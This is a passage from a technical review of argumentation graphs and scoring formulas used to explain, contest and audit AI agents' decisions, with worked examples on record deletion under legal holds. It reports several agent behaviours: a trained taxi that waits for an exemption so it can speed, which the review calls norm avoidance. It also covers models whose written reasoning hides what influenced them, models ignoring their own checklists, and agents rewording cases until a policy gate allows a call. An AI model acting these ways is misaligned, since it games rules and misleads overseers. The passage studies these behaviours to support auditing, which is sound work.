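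In an example that demonstrates the explanations, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi goes west, toward the shelter. East, west and north tie for the fewest violations, at three each. In the comparison of values, going west promotes Safety but opposes Duty, while going east or north promotes Duty but opposes Safety. The taxi goes west because Safety outranks Duty.

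But this explanation does not use the same norms as the performance test. Neufeld and van Berkel say in a footnote that they left out the emergency permission so that Safety and Duty would conflict. If they had included it, the duty to the passenger would not apply during a hurricane. Going west would then violate one norm and going east two, so the filter would exclude east without comparing values. The taxi would go west either way, but with the permission included, the passenger should be told that the duty did not apply, rather than that the taxi broke it for the sake of safety.

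The filter's method of counting can also produce bad decisions. Suppose keeping a customer's records violates two minor duties, to delete on request and to confirm the deletion, while deleting them violates a legal hold. The filter would allow only deletion, because one violation is fewer than two. The ranking of values would not help, since it applies only to ties. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the norms, because a duty written as two norms can count twice. The first tier does list the number of violations for every action, so a reader could at least notice that the count had decided the outcome.

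The wording of the trace comes from notes that the modeller attaches to the rules. For instance, the rule that requires the taxi to be at a safe place in an emergency has the note "Agent must be at a safe place because of emergency." If someone later changed the rule but not the note, the trace would still show the old text. An auditor therefore has to compare the notes with the rules.

Neufeld and van Berkel describe their explanations as understandable, but they tested only the taxi's behaviour and did not ask any readers to use the explanations. The paper therefore has no evidence on whether a passenger would understand why the taxi turned west, or whether an auditor would notice if it had turned west for the wrong reason.

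## Graphs with numerical strengths built by language models

People wrote most of the rules and arguments in the graphs described so far, which is slow work. A language model can write arguments for and against a decision in seconds. It can also score each argument, and a formula can then use the scores to determine which side wins.

The usual format is a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* (QBAF). It consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a *starting score* (or base score) from 0 to 1 for each argument. The starting score represents how convincing an argument is before anyone considers the others. A *gradual semantics* then computes a final *strength* from 0 to 1 for each argument, whereas Dung's semantics would only accept or reject it.

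### From starting scores to a verdict

Most of the systems below use a gradual semantics from 2016 called DF-QuAD. It starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the root, which is the argument for the decision. At each argument, it combines the strengths of all attackers into one number, and does the same for the supporters. Strengths v₁ to vₙ combine to

F = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

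and F is 0 if there are none. Attackers of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If v₀ is the argument's starting score, s its combined support and a its combined attack, its final strength is

- v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (s − a) if s is at least as large as a;
- v₀ − v₀ × (a − s) if a is larger.

Suppose the root claim, "delete the records", starts with a strength of 0.5. The privacy policy supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the legal hold attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The root's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so an agent that deletes records above 0.5 deletes them. If the legal hold's strength is 0.9 instead, the root's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the agent keeps them.

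Anyone can repeat both calculations, but they don't show whether the hold's strength should be 0.6 or 0.9. It is also unclear whether the number measures the probability that the hold is still in force, the importance of legal holds in general, or a mixture of the two.

Replies also weaken objections by degrees. If the argument that the firm has released the hold attacks the hold with a strength of 0.9, the hold drops from 0.6 to 0.06 and the root rises to 0.87. If the attack has a strength of 0.5, the hold drops only to 0.3 and the root rises to 0.75. In the grounded extension, an unattacked reply would have removed the hold altogether.

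This is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but it works poorly when some policies take priority over others. Suppose the hold scores 0.95 and three ordinary reasons for deletion score 0.7 each. The three combine to 0.973, the root ends at 0.51, and the agent deletes records that are under a legal hold. Repeating a reason can also reverse the decision. In the first example, if the graph lists the hold twice in different words, the two copies combine to 0.84 and the root drops from 0.6 to 0.48.

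### A model that writes and scores its own arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a way to make a language model judge claims through such a graph:

1. The model writes an argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one for and one against each of those.
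2. The model gives each argument a starting score.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the system returns "true" if it is above 0.5.

The first two steps can vary between runs, but the third always gives the same result for the same graph. Freedman and colleagues therefore call the graph a faithful explanation of the verdict. On three sets of claims, they found the method about as accurate as asking the model directly.

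In the smallest version, with one argument on each side and a claim that starts at 0.5, the claim ends above 0.5 exactly when its supporting argument has the higher score. To reach a verdict, the formula does little more than compare two scores that the model supplied.

The claim's own starting score can matter as much as the arguments. In the paper's example, the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works has a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking argument at 0.70, and its final score is 0.75. Starting the claim at 0.5 gives a final score of 0.575. Reaching 0.75 requires a starting score of about 0.71.

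Some versions also have the model score the claim itself, which adds its direct opinion to the result without any reasons. This often makes the system more accurate, but the graph then explains less of the verdict. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o mini on 500 claims about common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 74.8% when claims started at 0.5 and 81.6% when the model scored them.

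### Where the scores come from

Freedman and colleagues use the model's own scores because human ratings are expensive and people would probably disagree about them. They judge the scores by whether the final verdicts are correct. This can show whether the scores are useful on average, but an auditor usually has to judge a particular score.

Zhou and colleagues compared four ways to obtain scores. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. The other three generate ten samples and measure how much they differ. Asking directly was best, or tied for best, in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and graph settings, and never significantly worse than the best method. The choice made a large difference in some cases. With Gemma 2 on one dataset, asking directly gave 65.6% accuracy, while one of the sampling methods gave 46.4%.

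Other systems make the scores easier to inspect. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a separate model chooses one of seven labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", and a fixed table converts the label to a number. A reader can dispute "certain" more easily than 0.83. *ARGORA* (2026) averages a model's scores for relevance, evidence and logical soundness. It warns that extreme scores can outweigh the structure of the graph and that inflated scores make arguments hard to tell apart. Under DF-QuAD, for example, two attackers at 0.95 combine to 0.9975, so a third adds very little.

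*Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026) scores each argument by averaging five components. One of them is 1.0 for an argument involved in no contradictions, 0.7 for one contradiction and 0.3 for two or more. An auditor can recompute the average and see which component lowered it. But a language model counts the contradictions, and if an argument has one contradiction and the model misses it, the score is 0.06 too high. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains a model to do the scoring, partly on whether the final verdicts are correct, so an auditor has no written rule to check.

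There is little evidence on how much the scores vary when a model assigns them again. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment only once. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) say that model-assigned scores in their system can vary between runs. In one of their examples, two possible labels for a temperature sensor finish with 0.045 and 0.044, so a tiny change could reverse the order. The system rescales these numbers to 1.00 and 0.99 for display, which a reviewer might mistake for high confidence.

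Research on language models as judges offers ways to measure how consistent their judgments are. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare pairs of arguments in three independent runs and measures how well the runs agree. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) varies the scoring prompt and measures how often the scores change and by how much. A firm could run both tests on its own agent. It should also count how often the decision changes, because even a small change in a score can reverse the decision, and a large one may not.

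An auditor can also test a stored decision without running a model. If the graph is a tree, an argument counts for the root when the path between them contains an even number of attacks, and against it when the number is odd. To allow for errors of up to 0.1, the auditor lowers every score on the winning side by 0.1, raises every score on the losing side by the same amount, and recomputes once. In the first deletion example, both scores become 0.7 and the root is exactly 0.5. Errors smaller than 0.1 therefore cannot change the decision, but larger ones can. At exactly 0.5, the decision depends on the tie rule. Zhou and colleagues count 0.5 as false, while Ng and colleagues count it as true.

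### General graphs mined from policy documents

Argumentative LLMs write a new graph for every case, so two customers with the same request may get different arguments. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present a system called ArgEval that builds its graphs once, from policy documents:

1. A language model reads the documents and lists the available options.
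2. For each option, it writes arguments for and against, scores them, and describes when each one applies.
3. It translates these conditions into a formal format that a program can check.
4. For a new case, the model extracts the relevant facts from a description. A program removes every argument whose condition is not met, along with any arguments below it, and DF-QuAD computes the strength of each option.

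A general graph for "delete the records" might contain an argument about legal holds that applies only if a hold is in force. If the customer has no hold, the program removes the argument, and an auditor can check why. But the program also removes it if the model fails to extract a hold from the case description. The auditor therefore needs the general graph and the extracted facts as well as the graph for the case.

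Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients who differed in age, tumour location, general condition, a tumour marker and sex. An oncologist helped write and reviewed the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. One baseline was a language model that gave a score directly, and the other was a version of Argumentative LLMs that built a new graph for every patient and treatment. The table shows how often the scores matched the labels with two models.

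| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Text generated (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| Argumentative LLMs, four versions | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, eight versions | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

The best version of ArgEval had the highest match rate and used a fraction of the computation, but that version would have been hard to pick in advance. For example, a template of critical questions raised the match rate of gpt-oss-20b from 69.1% to 80.1% in graphs with one layer of arguments, but lowered it from 84.9% to 70.1% in graphs with two. Dejl and colleagues suggest that ArgEval is sensitive to such changes because any flaw in a general graph affects every later case.

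The match rate is also lenient. A score between 0.5 and 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three labels, and half of the versions give that score to any treatment to which no argument applies. A second measure, which compares treatment rankings, doesn't have this problem. On that measure, the version with the best match rate scored 0.977 out of 1, compared with 0.953 for asking the same model directly.

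### Accuracy with and without the graph

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) reports less favourable results for the earlier methods. It used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates and discussions, such as whether the petitioner won a case at the US Supreme Court. A language model that answered directly was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for Argumentative LLMs. In fact-checking tasks, ArgRAG, which builds a QBAF from retrieved documents, was less accurate in all six comparisons than a model that simply read the same documents.

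Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, reached 78.4% accuracy on the debates. It writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and scores each argument separately from its link to the argument above it. The root's starting strength comes from a second model, which returns probabilities instead of text. That model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the graph added only 1.4 percentage points. When the root started at 0.5 instead, accuracy dropped to 74.8%, about the same as asking the language model directly. When the second model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

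One result favours computing the verdict with a formula. Han and colleagues' formula was 78.4% accurate, compared with 75.1% when a language model decided from the finished graph. A firm that fixes the formula in advance may therefore lose no accuracy. However, none of these experiments tested deciding which policy prevails, which is quite different from predicting who wins a debate.

The paper also shows that a verdict can depend on the weights of just two links. In a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the second model gave the winning side only 0.385. The graph raised this to 0.526, which gave the correct verdict. With the two weights set to zero, the score would have been 0.492 and the verdict wrong. An auditor can recompute these scores, but the weights are still a model's estimates of how relevant two rebuttals were.

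### How much each argument moved the result

In a large graph, a reader will want to know which arguments to check first. *Contribution functions* measure how much each argument changed the outcome. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions, which can give very different results.

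Suppose "delete the records" starts with a strength of 0.5, the privacy policy supports it with 0.8, and the legal hold and the retention policy each attack it with 0.9. The attacks combine to 0.99, the final strength of "delete the records" is 0.405, and the agent keeps the records.

| Measure | Privacy policy | Legal hold | Retention policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: change in the result due to the argument's presence | +0.400 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
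| Shapley value: average effect of adding the argument, over all possible orders | +0.400 | −0.248 | −0.248 |
| Gradient: rate of change as the argument's starting score changes | +0.500 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

Removing the hold alone hardly changes the root's strength, because the retention policy would still have blocked deletion. If both were removed, the root's strength would be 0.9. Naudot and colleagues therefore define contributions for sets of arguments, and the joint contribution of these two is −0.495. In an example with a different gradual semantics, they show that two arguments can each lower the result on their own but raise it together.

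The gradient can be zero even when arguments affect the result. If two attackers both have a strength of 1 and there are no supporters, the root's strength falls from 0.5 to 0. But both gradients are zero, because a small change to one attacker's strength makes no difference while the other's stays at 1. Shapley values add up to the total change in the result, but the number of combinations to compute doubles with each additional argument.

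Removal seems the most useful measure for an audit, as in graphs without scores. An auditor should also try removing arguments in pairs, at least those that attack the decision directly. The gradient is better for finding scores where a small error would matter.

### Changing the graph and recomputing

A system is *contestable* if people can challenge its decisions and have mistakes corrected. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes objections to an output, to the reasoning behind it, and to the model as a whole. The paper says contestability requires explanations, grounds for the objection, a way to correct the system, and interaction between the two sides.

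A QBAF makes the correction simple, since a user can change a score or add an argument and recompute the result. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application for this, with a slider for each score and buttons to add supporters and attackers. In the first deletion example, moving the hold's slider from 0.6 to 0.9 would reverse the decision. This effect is predictable, whereas a language model might respond to the same objection in many different ways.

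Akhtar and Freeman give an invented example in which a reviewer has a good reason for the change. An air-conditioning unit has failed, and the system must decide whether the cause was a faulty sensor or a loose damper linkage. Scored with a different formula from DF-QuAD, the sensor leads by 0.907 to 0.839. One argument for the sensor cites a service bulletin that covers serial numbers 1000 to 1999, but this unit is number 2407. The reviewer rejects that argument and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor did not help. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, and the linkage wins. The proposed record keeps the rejected argument along with the reviewer's identity and reasons.

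The reviewer could find this error because the argument cited its source. A second problem, which is easier to miss, is that two of the other arguments for the sensor come from the same warranty claim. Akhtar and Freeman warn that repeating evidence this way can inflate a score. Recomputing their example with only one of the two arguments gives the sensor a score of about zero, so the linkage would have won before any review.

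In both of these systems, a correction applies to one case, but ArgEval's graphs are shared across cases, so a correction also affects later ones. Dejl and colleagues tested this on the version with a match rate of 80.1%. For one patient, it had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a drug that was a possible treatment. They adjusted the scores in the radiotherapy graph. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts relevant to surgery, because the model had failed to recognise that the reasons against operating applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The match rate for all 360 patients rose to 87.8%, or about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240.

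This is an impressive gain from a single case, but a third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so the correction applied to many similar cases. Real requests to a firm may vary more. A mistaken correction would also affect every case it applied to, so a firm would need to know which version of the graph each decision used.

The new descriptions are also easier for someone else to check than the new scores, because they make a claim about medicine that another oncologist could confirm or dispute. The researchers chose the new scores to bring the radiotherapy option just below 0.5, and one can't tell from the numbers alone whether the new scores are better than the old ones.

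Finding numbers that produce a desired result is easy. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give each link in the graph a weight from 0 to 1 and look for weights that bring an argument to a chosen strength. They prove that every strength between the lowest and highest attainable values can be reached. Their algorithm found such weights for every random graph they tried, though it sometimes needed more than one attempt. In the first deletion example, changing only the weights can give any result from 0.2 to 0.9, so the same two arguments can justify either decision.

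Yin and colleagues developed this method to help people correct a system, but a firm could just as easily use it to justify a decision it had already made. A log of old and new scores would not show which of these had happened. A reviewer who raises the hold's score to 0.9 should therefore have to cite something others can check, such as the hold notice.

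## Whether the graph determined the action or was drawn afterwards

If a firm can find scores that justify a decision it has already made, a graph that matches the action may have played no part in choosing it. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to look at how the firm connected the graph to the agent. The table applies the four main arrangements to the deletion case.

| Arrangement | How it works | What a matching graph proves |
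|---|---|---|
| Executed | A program computes the grounded extension and deletes the records if A is in it. | The graph produced the action. |
| Limiting | A program rules out forbidden actions, and the agent chooses among the rest. | The action was permitted. |
| Training | The graph penalises violations while the agent is learning. The agent later acts without it. | The action complied with the norms the agent was trained on. |
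| Retrospective | The agent deletes the records, and a model then writes a graph. | Someone can make a case for the action. |

All four can leave the same graph in the file, so the auditor also needs to know how the system works and what its logs contain.

### Graphs that carry out or restrict the action

Once an executed graph is complete, the agent has no choice left. Argumentative LLMs and ArgEval compute their verdicts this way, but neither acts on them. The auditor still has to confirm that only the program can call the deletion tool, because an agent with its own access could have deleted the records regardless of what the program computed.

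*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes Jiminy, an adviser for artificial agents that uses a limiting graph. For a smart home, the stakeholders might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Each has an *avatar*, a stored set of rules from which software builds arguments. If these arguments conflict and don't settle the matter, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms, and it ranks the stakeholders only if that also fails. The result is a set of permitted actions, much like the output of the Normative Narrator's filter.

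Suppose the agent may either delete the records at once or send the customer a copy first. The graph shows that both are acceptable, but it does not show why the agent sent no copy. If two policies tie and the firm permits the agent to follow either, the graph leaves the whole decision to the agent.

Some recent systems check an agent's tool calls before they run. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into rules that allow or block each call. The check uses no language model and relies only on facts from tool results and users' messages, never on the agent's own claims. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does a similar check in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and lets the agent correct a denied call. An auditor should look at the denied calls too, because an agent that needed several attempts may have changed its account of the case until one was allowed.

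These systems apply rules directly and do not weigh arguments, but a firm could combine the two. A program would build the graph from the policies and the register of legal holds, and the gate would allow the deletion only if A was in the grounded extension. The agent could not open the gate by claiming that the hold was over.

### A taxi trained by its stakeholders' arguments

The thesis on Pinocchio also presents its own system, π-NoCCHIO, which uses avatars to train a reinforcement-learning agent. In its main example, the agent is a taxi and the stakeholders are the taxi company and law enforcement. Training works as follows:

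1. After each action, a program turns the taxi's situation into facts, such as "on the road" or "parking within 40 metres".
2. The avatars turn these facts into arguments. For each norm, the program pools the relevant arguments and computes the grounded extension.
3. If the extension contains the norm and the taxi is not complying with it, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.
4. From these signals and its ordinary rewards, the taxi learns to estimate the violations and the reward that each action will bring. It then considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

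Suppose the taxi stops on a city road next to an almost empty car park. Taxis are normally exempt from the norm against stopping on the road, but the nearby parking defeats that exemption, so the norm applies and the taxi receives −1. In the thesis's example of a later choice, a customer is waiting nearby. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and driving to the car park at 70 km/h has 80, but each would violate a norm. The taxi drives there at 50 km/h instead, because this violates no norm, although its expected reward is only 60.

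After training, the taxi needs only its learned estimates, so the firm can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' rules private. After an accident, the firm can reconnect the avatars to compute which norms applied. The thesis says this would give an investigator "hints" about what led to the action. They can only be hints because the taxi acted on its estimates, which may have been wrong.

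The experiments also show that the cause of an action can lie outside the graph. One version of the taxi, set to tolerate one violation, cut across a pavement to earn more reward. The stricter version, trained on the same norms, did not. A reconnected graph would show the violation but not the tolerance setting that allowed it.

In another experiment, the taxi earned the highest possible reward without any violations. It waited until evening, when carrying a passenger made it count as late and so exempted it from the speed limit. The thesis calls this *norm avoidance*. A reconnected graph for the moment of speeding would correctly show a valid exception, but not that the taxi had waited for it. The thesis proposes holding an agent responsible for such an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. An auditor also needs the earlier actions to apply this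 test. An agent that left deletion requests unanswered until a retention rule took effect would also look compliant to an auditor who saw only its last step.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from graphs like ArgEval's as "faithful by construction". This is true of the step from graph to verdict, since the formula uses only the graph. Ng and colleagues more precisely call the verdict faithful to the reasoning presented in the graph. But neither description covers the earlier step, in which a language model chose the arguments, scores and attacks.

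In the earlier example with scores, the agent keeps the records if the model gives the legal hold 0.9 and deletes them if it gives 0.6. Suppose the case file contains an email from a sales manager who wants the records deleted, and reading it lowered the model's score from 0.9 to 0.6. The graph correctly shows why a score of 0.6 leads to deletion, but it omits the email that lowered the score.

ArgEval is less exposed to this problem because it scores its arguments before the case arrives. The email could affect only the facts the model extracts from the case description. The model could still have misread the policy documents or given too little weight to legal holds in general.

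### Judging the arguments whatever their source

One reply is that the origin of a graph doesn't matter. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2025) points out that we can't observe the neural processes behind people's decisions either, and that society instead evaluates the arguments people give. It proposes treating AI systems the same way.

In their own system, language models write a risk assessment together. Other models then extract the claims from the text and label pairs of claims as supporting, attacking or unrelated. Users can add known facts, and a program finds any claims that these facts attack. The graph is drawn after the text is written, but it can still expose a false claim. In the deletion case, a register entry showing an open hold would attack E, "the firm has released the hold", no matter who wrote it.

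Extracting a graph from text also introduces errors. On short argumentative texts, the model that labels the pairs scored 0.79, where 1 would mean no missed or false labels. A reviewer may therefore be judging attacks that are not in the original text.

Judging the graph on its merits is enough if the question is whether one decision was right, as it usually is for a customer, and someone can check the facts independently. It is not enough if the auditor wants to know how the agent will decide other cases, or whether it used a reason it should have ignored. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write rationales, not that it has identified the source of a decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the concepts that models' explanations implied had influenced their answers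 with the concepts that actually had. It found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and medical explanations that misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer. If every decision comes with a respectable argument, as with the company that rejected job applicants by neighbourhood, a reviewer who reads the arguments one at a time could approve them all.

### How often written reasoning leaves out an influence

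Whether the graph was drawn before or after the action would matter less if models reliably wrote down what influenced them. A common test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models seldom mentioned the hints in such tests, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers. Dejl and colleagues cite Barez and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that a model's written chain of thought is not enough to explain its decisions faithfully.

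The emails and files that agents retrieve also influence them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with 5,100 prompts and 15 open-weight models. They asked the models for a view on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and included a cue about the user's preferences. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or Slack messages, from which the model had to infer the preference. They counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

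The main measure is the share of all cases with a cue in which the answer followed the preference but the reasoning did not record a decision to follow it. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision for 30 of them, the rate is 20%. For every model, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool.

Instructions did not reliably help. Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because cues in the user's message more often had an unrecorded influence. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

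This is a problem for a firm whose agent gets most of its information through tools. But the questions were about opinions, not conflicting policies, and another language model judged whether the reasoning recorded the influence. A second judge counted the influence as recorded more often for every model, but found the same main pattern.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. For every model tested, the model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Written reasons therefore carry information about how a model decides, but an auditor who relied on them would still mispredict many decisions.

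A firm can't simply look up how faithful its model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measure and report faithfulness differently.

### Editing a checklist to see whether the decision changes

A model can also write its reasons in a structured form before it decides. This falls between an executed graph and a retrospective one, because the structure comes before the decision but no program enforces it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested whether such structures control the decision.

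The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule derives the answer from the structure. In one, the model fills in a true-or-false checklist for a chemistry answer, and the grade follows from the weights of the items. They then changed the structure, kept the original question and asked the model for a new decision. A model that relied on the structure would give the answer that the edited structure implies.

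They tested 12 open models on four tasks. The table shows the results for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | Structure | Decision matched the structure before the edit | Matched both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | checklist | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims | answers to sub-questions | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements against tables | query | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | step-by-step trace | 74% | 16% |

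The drop averaged about 20 percentage points across the models on every task except checking statements against tables, where it was smaller. An auditor who only compared the stored structure with the decision would have missed these failures.

Models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. If a firm has reviewers correct an agent's graph, the agent may therefore ignore the corrections. Stronger instructions did not reliably solve the problem. When one model was prompted to treat the structure as "the ultimate truth", its score on checking claims fell from 31% to 21%.

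When the model instead passed the structure to a tool that computed the answer, the drop shrank to less than 3 points in most of the combinations tested, so part of the original problem was that models struggled to apply the rule themselves. When predicting a program's output, however, capable models seem to have ignored the trace and worked out the answer directly from the code.

The models were mostly small by current standards, and the researchers switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so newer agents may do better. Even so, a firm has good reason to have a program compute the graph's outcome rather than ask the model to read the graph and decide.

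### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can run a similar test on a firm's own agent, using a copy of the system that cannot delete real records. Each edit to the graph has a predictable outcome under the grounded extension:

| Edit to the deletion graph | Action the graph implies |
|---|---|
| Remove E, "the firm has released the hold" | keep |
| Remove C, "these are transcripts, not invoices" | keep |
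| Reverse the attack from E to D | keep |
| Add "the billing complaint is closed", with no attacks | delete |

The last edit is a control. If the agent stops deleting records after an irrelevant addition, it is reacting to the presence of a change and not to the content of the arguments. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, says each decision should come with the conditions that would change it, which would make such tests easier.

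If the graph was drawn after the agent acted, the auditor has to edit the case, because editing the graph can't affect an action that came before it. For example, the auditor can add an open hold to a test copy of the register. If the agent still deletes the records but writes a different justification, the status of the hold did not determine its action. A trained agent like the taxi also has to be tested on altered cases, because editing its graph doesn't change its actions unless it is retrained.

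The auditor should also vary inputs that the graph does not mention, such as the sales manager's email. If removing the email changes the action, the graph left out a cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It reports finding concepts that significantly change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning.

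One run of each version is not enough, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and different explanations for identical inputs. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a sensible flight home from a conference one time, but the next time books a flight that leaves on the morning of the last day because it is on sale.

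If the agent deletes the records in all 20 reruns of the original case, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would act differently less than about 14% of the time. With 100 identical results, the figure falls to about 3%. If the agent also deletes the records in 11 of 20 reruns without E, then E influences the action but does not determine it. If the action stays the same while the arguments change from run to run, the graph is probably a rationalisation.

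Reruns require the same model version, instructions and data as the original decision. Even then, they show only how the system tends to behave. To establish what happened in the original case, the auditor has to compare the graph with the action log. If the log shows the deletion at 10:02 and the graph at 10:05, the graph came too late to determine the action. If E is attributed to the register but the log contains no query to it, the agent got E from somewhere else or made it up.

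A graph written at 10:01 could still be a rationalisation, as the models that ignored their own checklists show. The log is much stronger evidence that the graph determined the action if a gate controls the deletion tool and records which version of the graph it evaluated and which call it then allowed.

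## Checking one published argument trail by hand

An agent can do exactly what its graph implies and still be wrong because the graph lacks an attack. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check on paper. In the ArgRE system, five agents built on language models negotiate software requirements, which state what a program must do. Each agent argues for a different quality, such as safety, efficiency or low energy use. The system then turns the log of their negotiation into an argumentation framework and computes which requirements to keep. The record is meant to show an auditor which objections the agents raised to each accepted requirement and how they dealt with them.

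### Six arguments and seven attacks

The example concerns software that combines data from a self-driving car's sensors. The Safety agent proposes allowing 500 milliseconds for this, to leave time for careful verification. The Efficiency agent objects because the car's planning cycle is 30 milliseconds. After two revisions, they agree on a design.

| | Agent | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Safety | proposal | Combine the data within 500 ms. |
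| a2 | Efficiency | critique | That is too long. The limit must be 30 ms. |
| a3 | Safety | refinement | Use a fast path (30 ms) for 95% of cases and a thorough path (500 ms) for anomalies. |
| a4 | Efficiency | critique | The thorough path must run in the background, the fast path must cover 99% of cases, and there must be a fallback. |
| a5 | Safety | refinement | Adopt a design that meets these conditions. |
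| a6 | Efficiency | proposal | Accept that design. |

Three fixed rules generate attacks. A critique attacks the proposal it rejects, a refinement attacks the earlier version it replaces, and a refinement attacks the critique it resolves. A language model can add further attacks where it detects a conflict in meaning. The example has seven attacks:

| Attack | Reason |
|---|---|
| a2 on a1 | critique of the first version |
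| a3 on a1 | the second version replaces the first |
| a3 on a2 | the second version resolves the critique |
| a4 on a3 | critique of the second version |
| a5 on a3 | the third version replaces the second |
| a5 on a4 | the third version resolves the critique |
| a6 on a2 | conflict in meaning, attributed to the language model |

Nothing attacks a5 or a6, so both enter the grounded extension in the first round. Together they attack a2, a3 and a4. Only a2 and a3 attack a1, so a1 enters in the second round, and the procedure stops at {a1, a5, a6}. This result reinstates the 500 ms proposal alongside the design that replaced it.

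Using another semantics would not help, because every attack runs from a later argument to an earlier one. The graph therefore has no cycles, and its only preferred extension is the same set. The result also has a valid certificate, with a6 as the reply to a2 and a5 as the reply to a3.

For this result, the paper's main text reports {a1, a5, a6}, but the graph's caption gives {a5, a6}, and an earlier passage lists a1 among the replaced proposals that the system excludes. Only {a1, a5, a6} follows from the seven attacks.

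Cheng and colleagues defend the return of a1 by saying that it captures the original intent behind the revisions, while a5 is the requirement to implement. A later step merges overlapping requirements and keeps a1 only as an ancestor of a5. Their defense has some merit because a1 doesn't contradict a5. Software that meets a5's stricter limits also meets a1's 500 ms limit.

But a1 alone would allow software that takes 400 ms every time, which the Efficiency agent objected to. ArgRE's formula turns every accepted proposal or refinement into a requirement and has no separate category for original intent. Engineers therefore receive both requirements unless the merging step detects the overlap. If it does, the merging step rather than the argumentation removes the outdated requirement, so the auditor has to check that step too.

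### One doubtful attack and one missing attack

Without the attack from a6 on a2, the only remaining attacker of a2 is a3, which a5 defeats. a2 therefore enters the grounded extension, which becomes {a2, a5, a6}, and keeps a1 out. ArgRE omits critiques from its list of requirements, so the list no longer contains the 500 ms limit. However, the graph now accepts the Efficiency agent's first objection, which the agents had already resolved. This also weakens the defence of a1, because the original intent can't depend on whether a model detected a conflict between a6 and a2.

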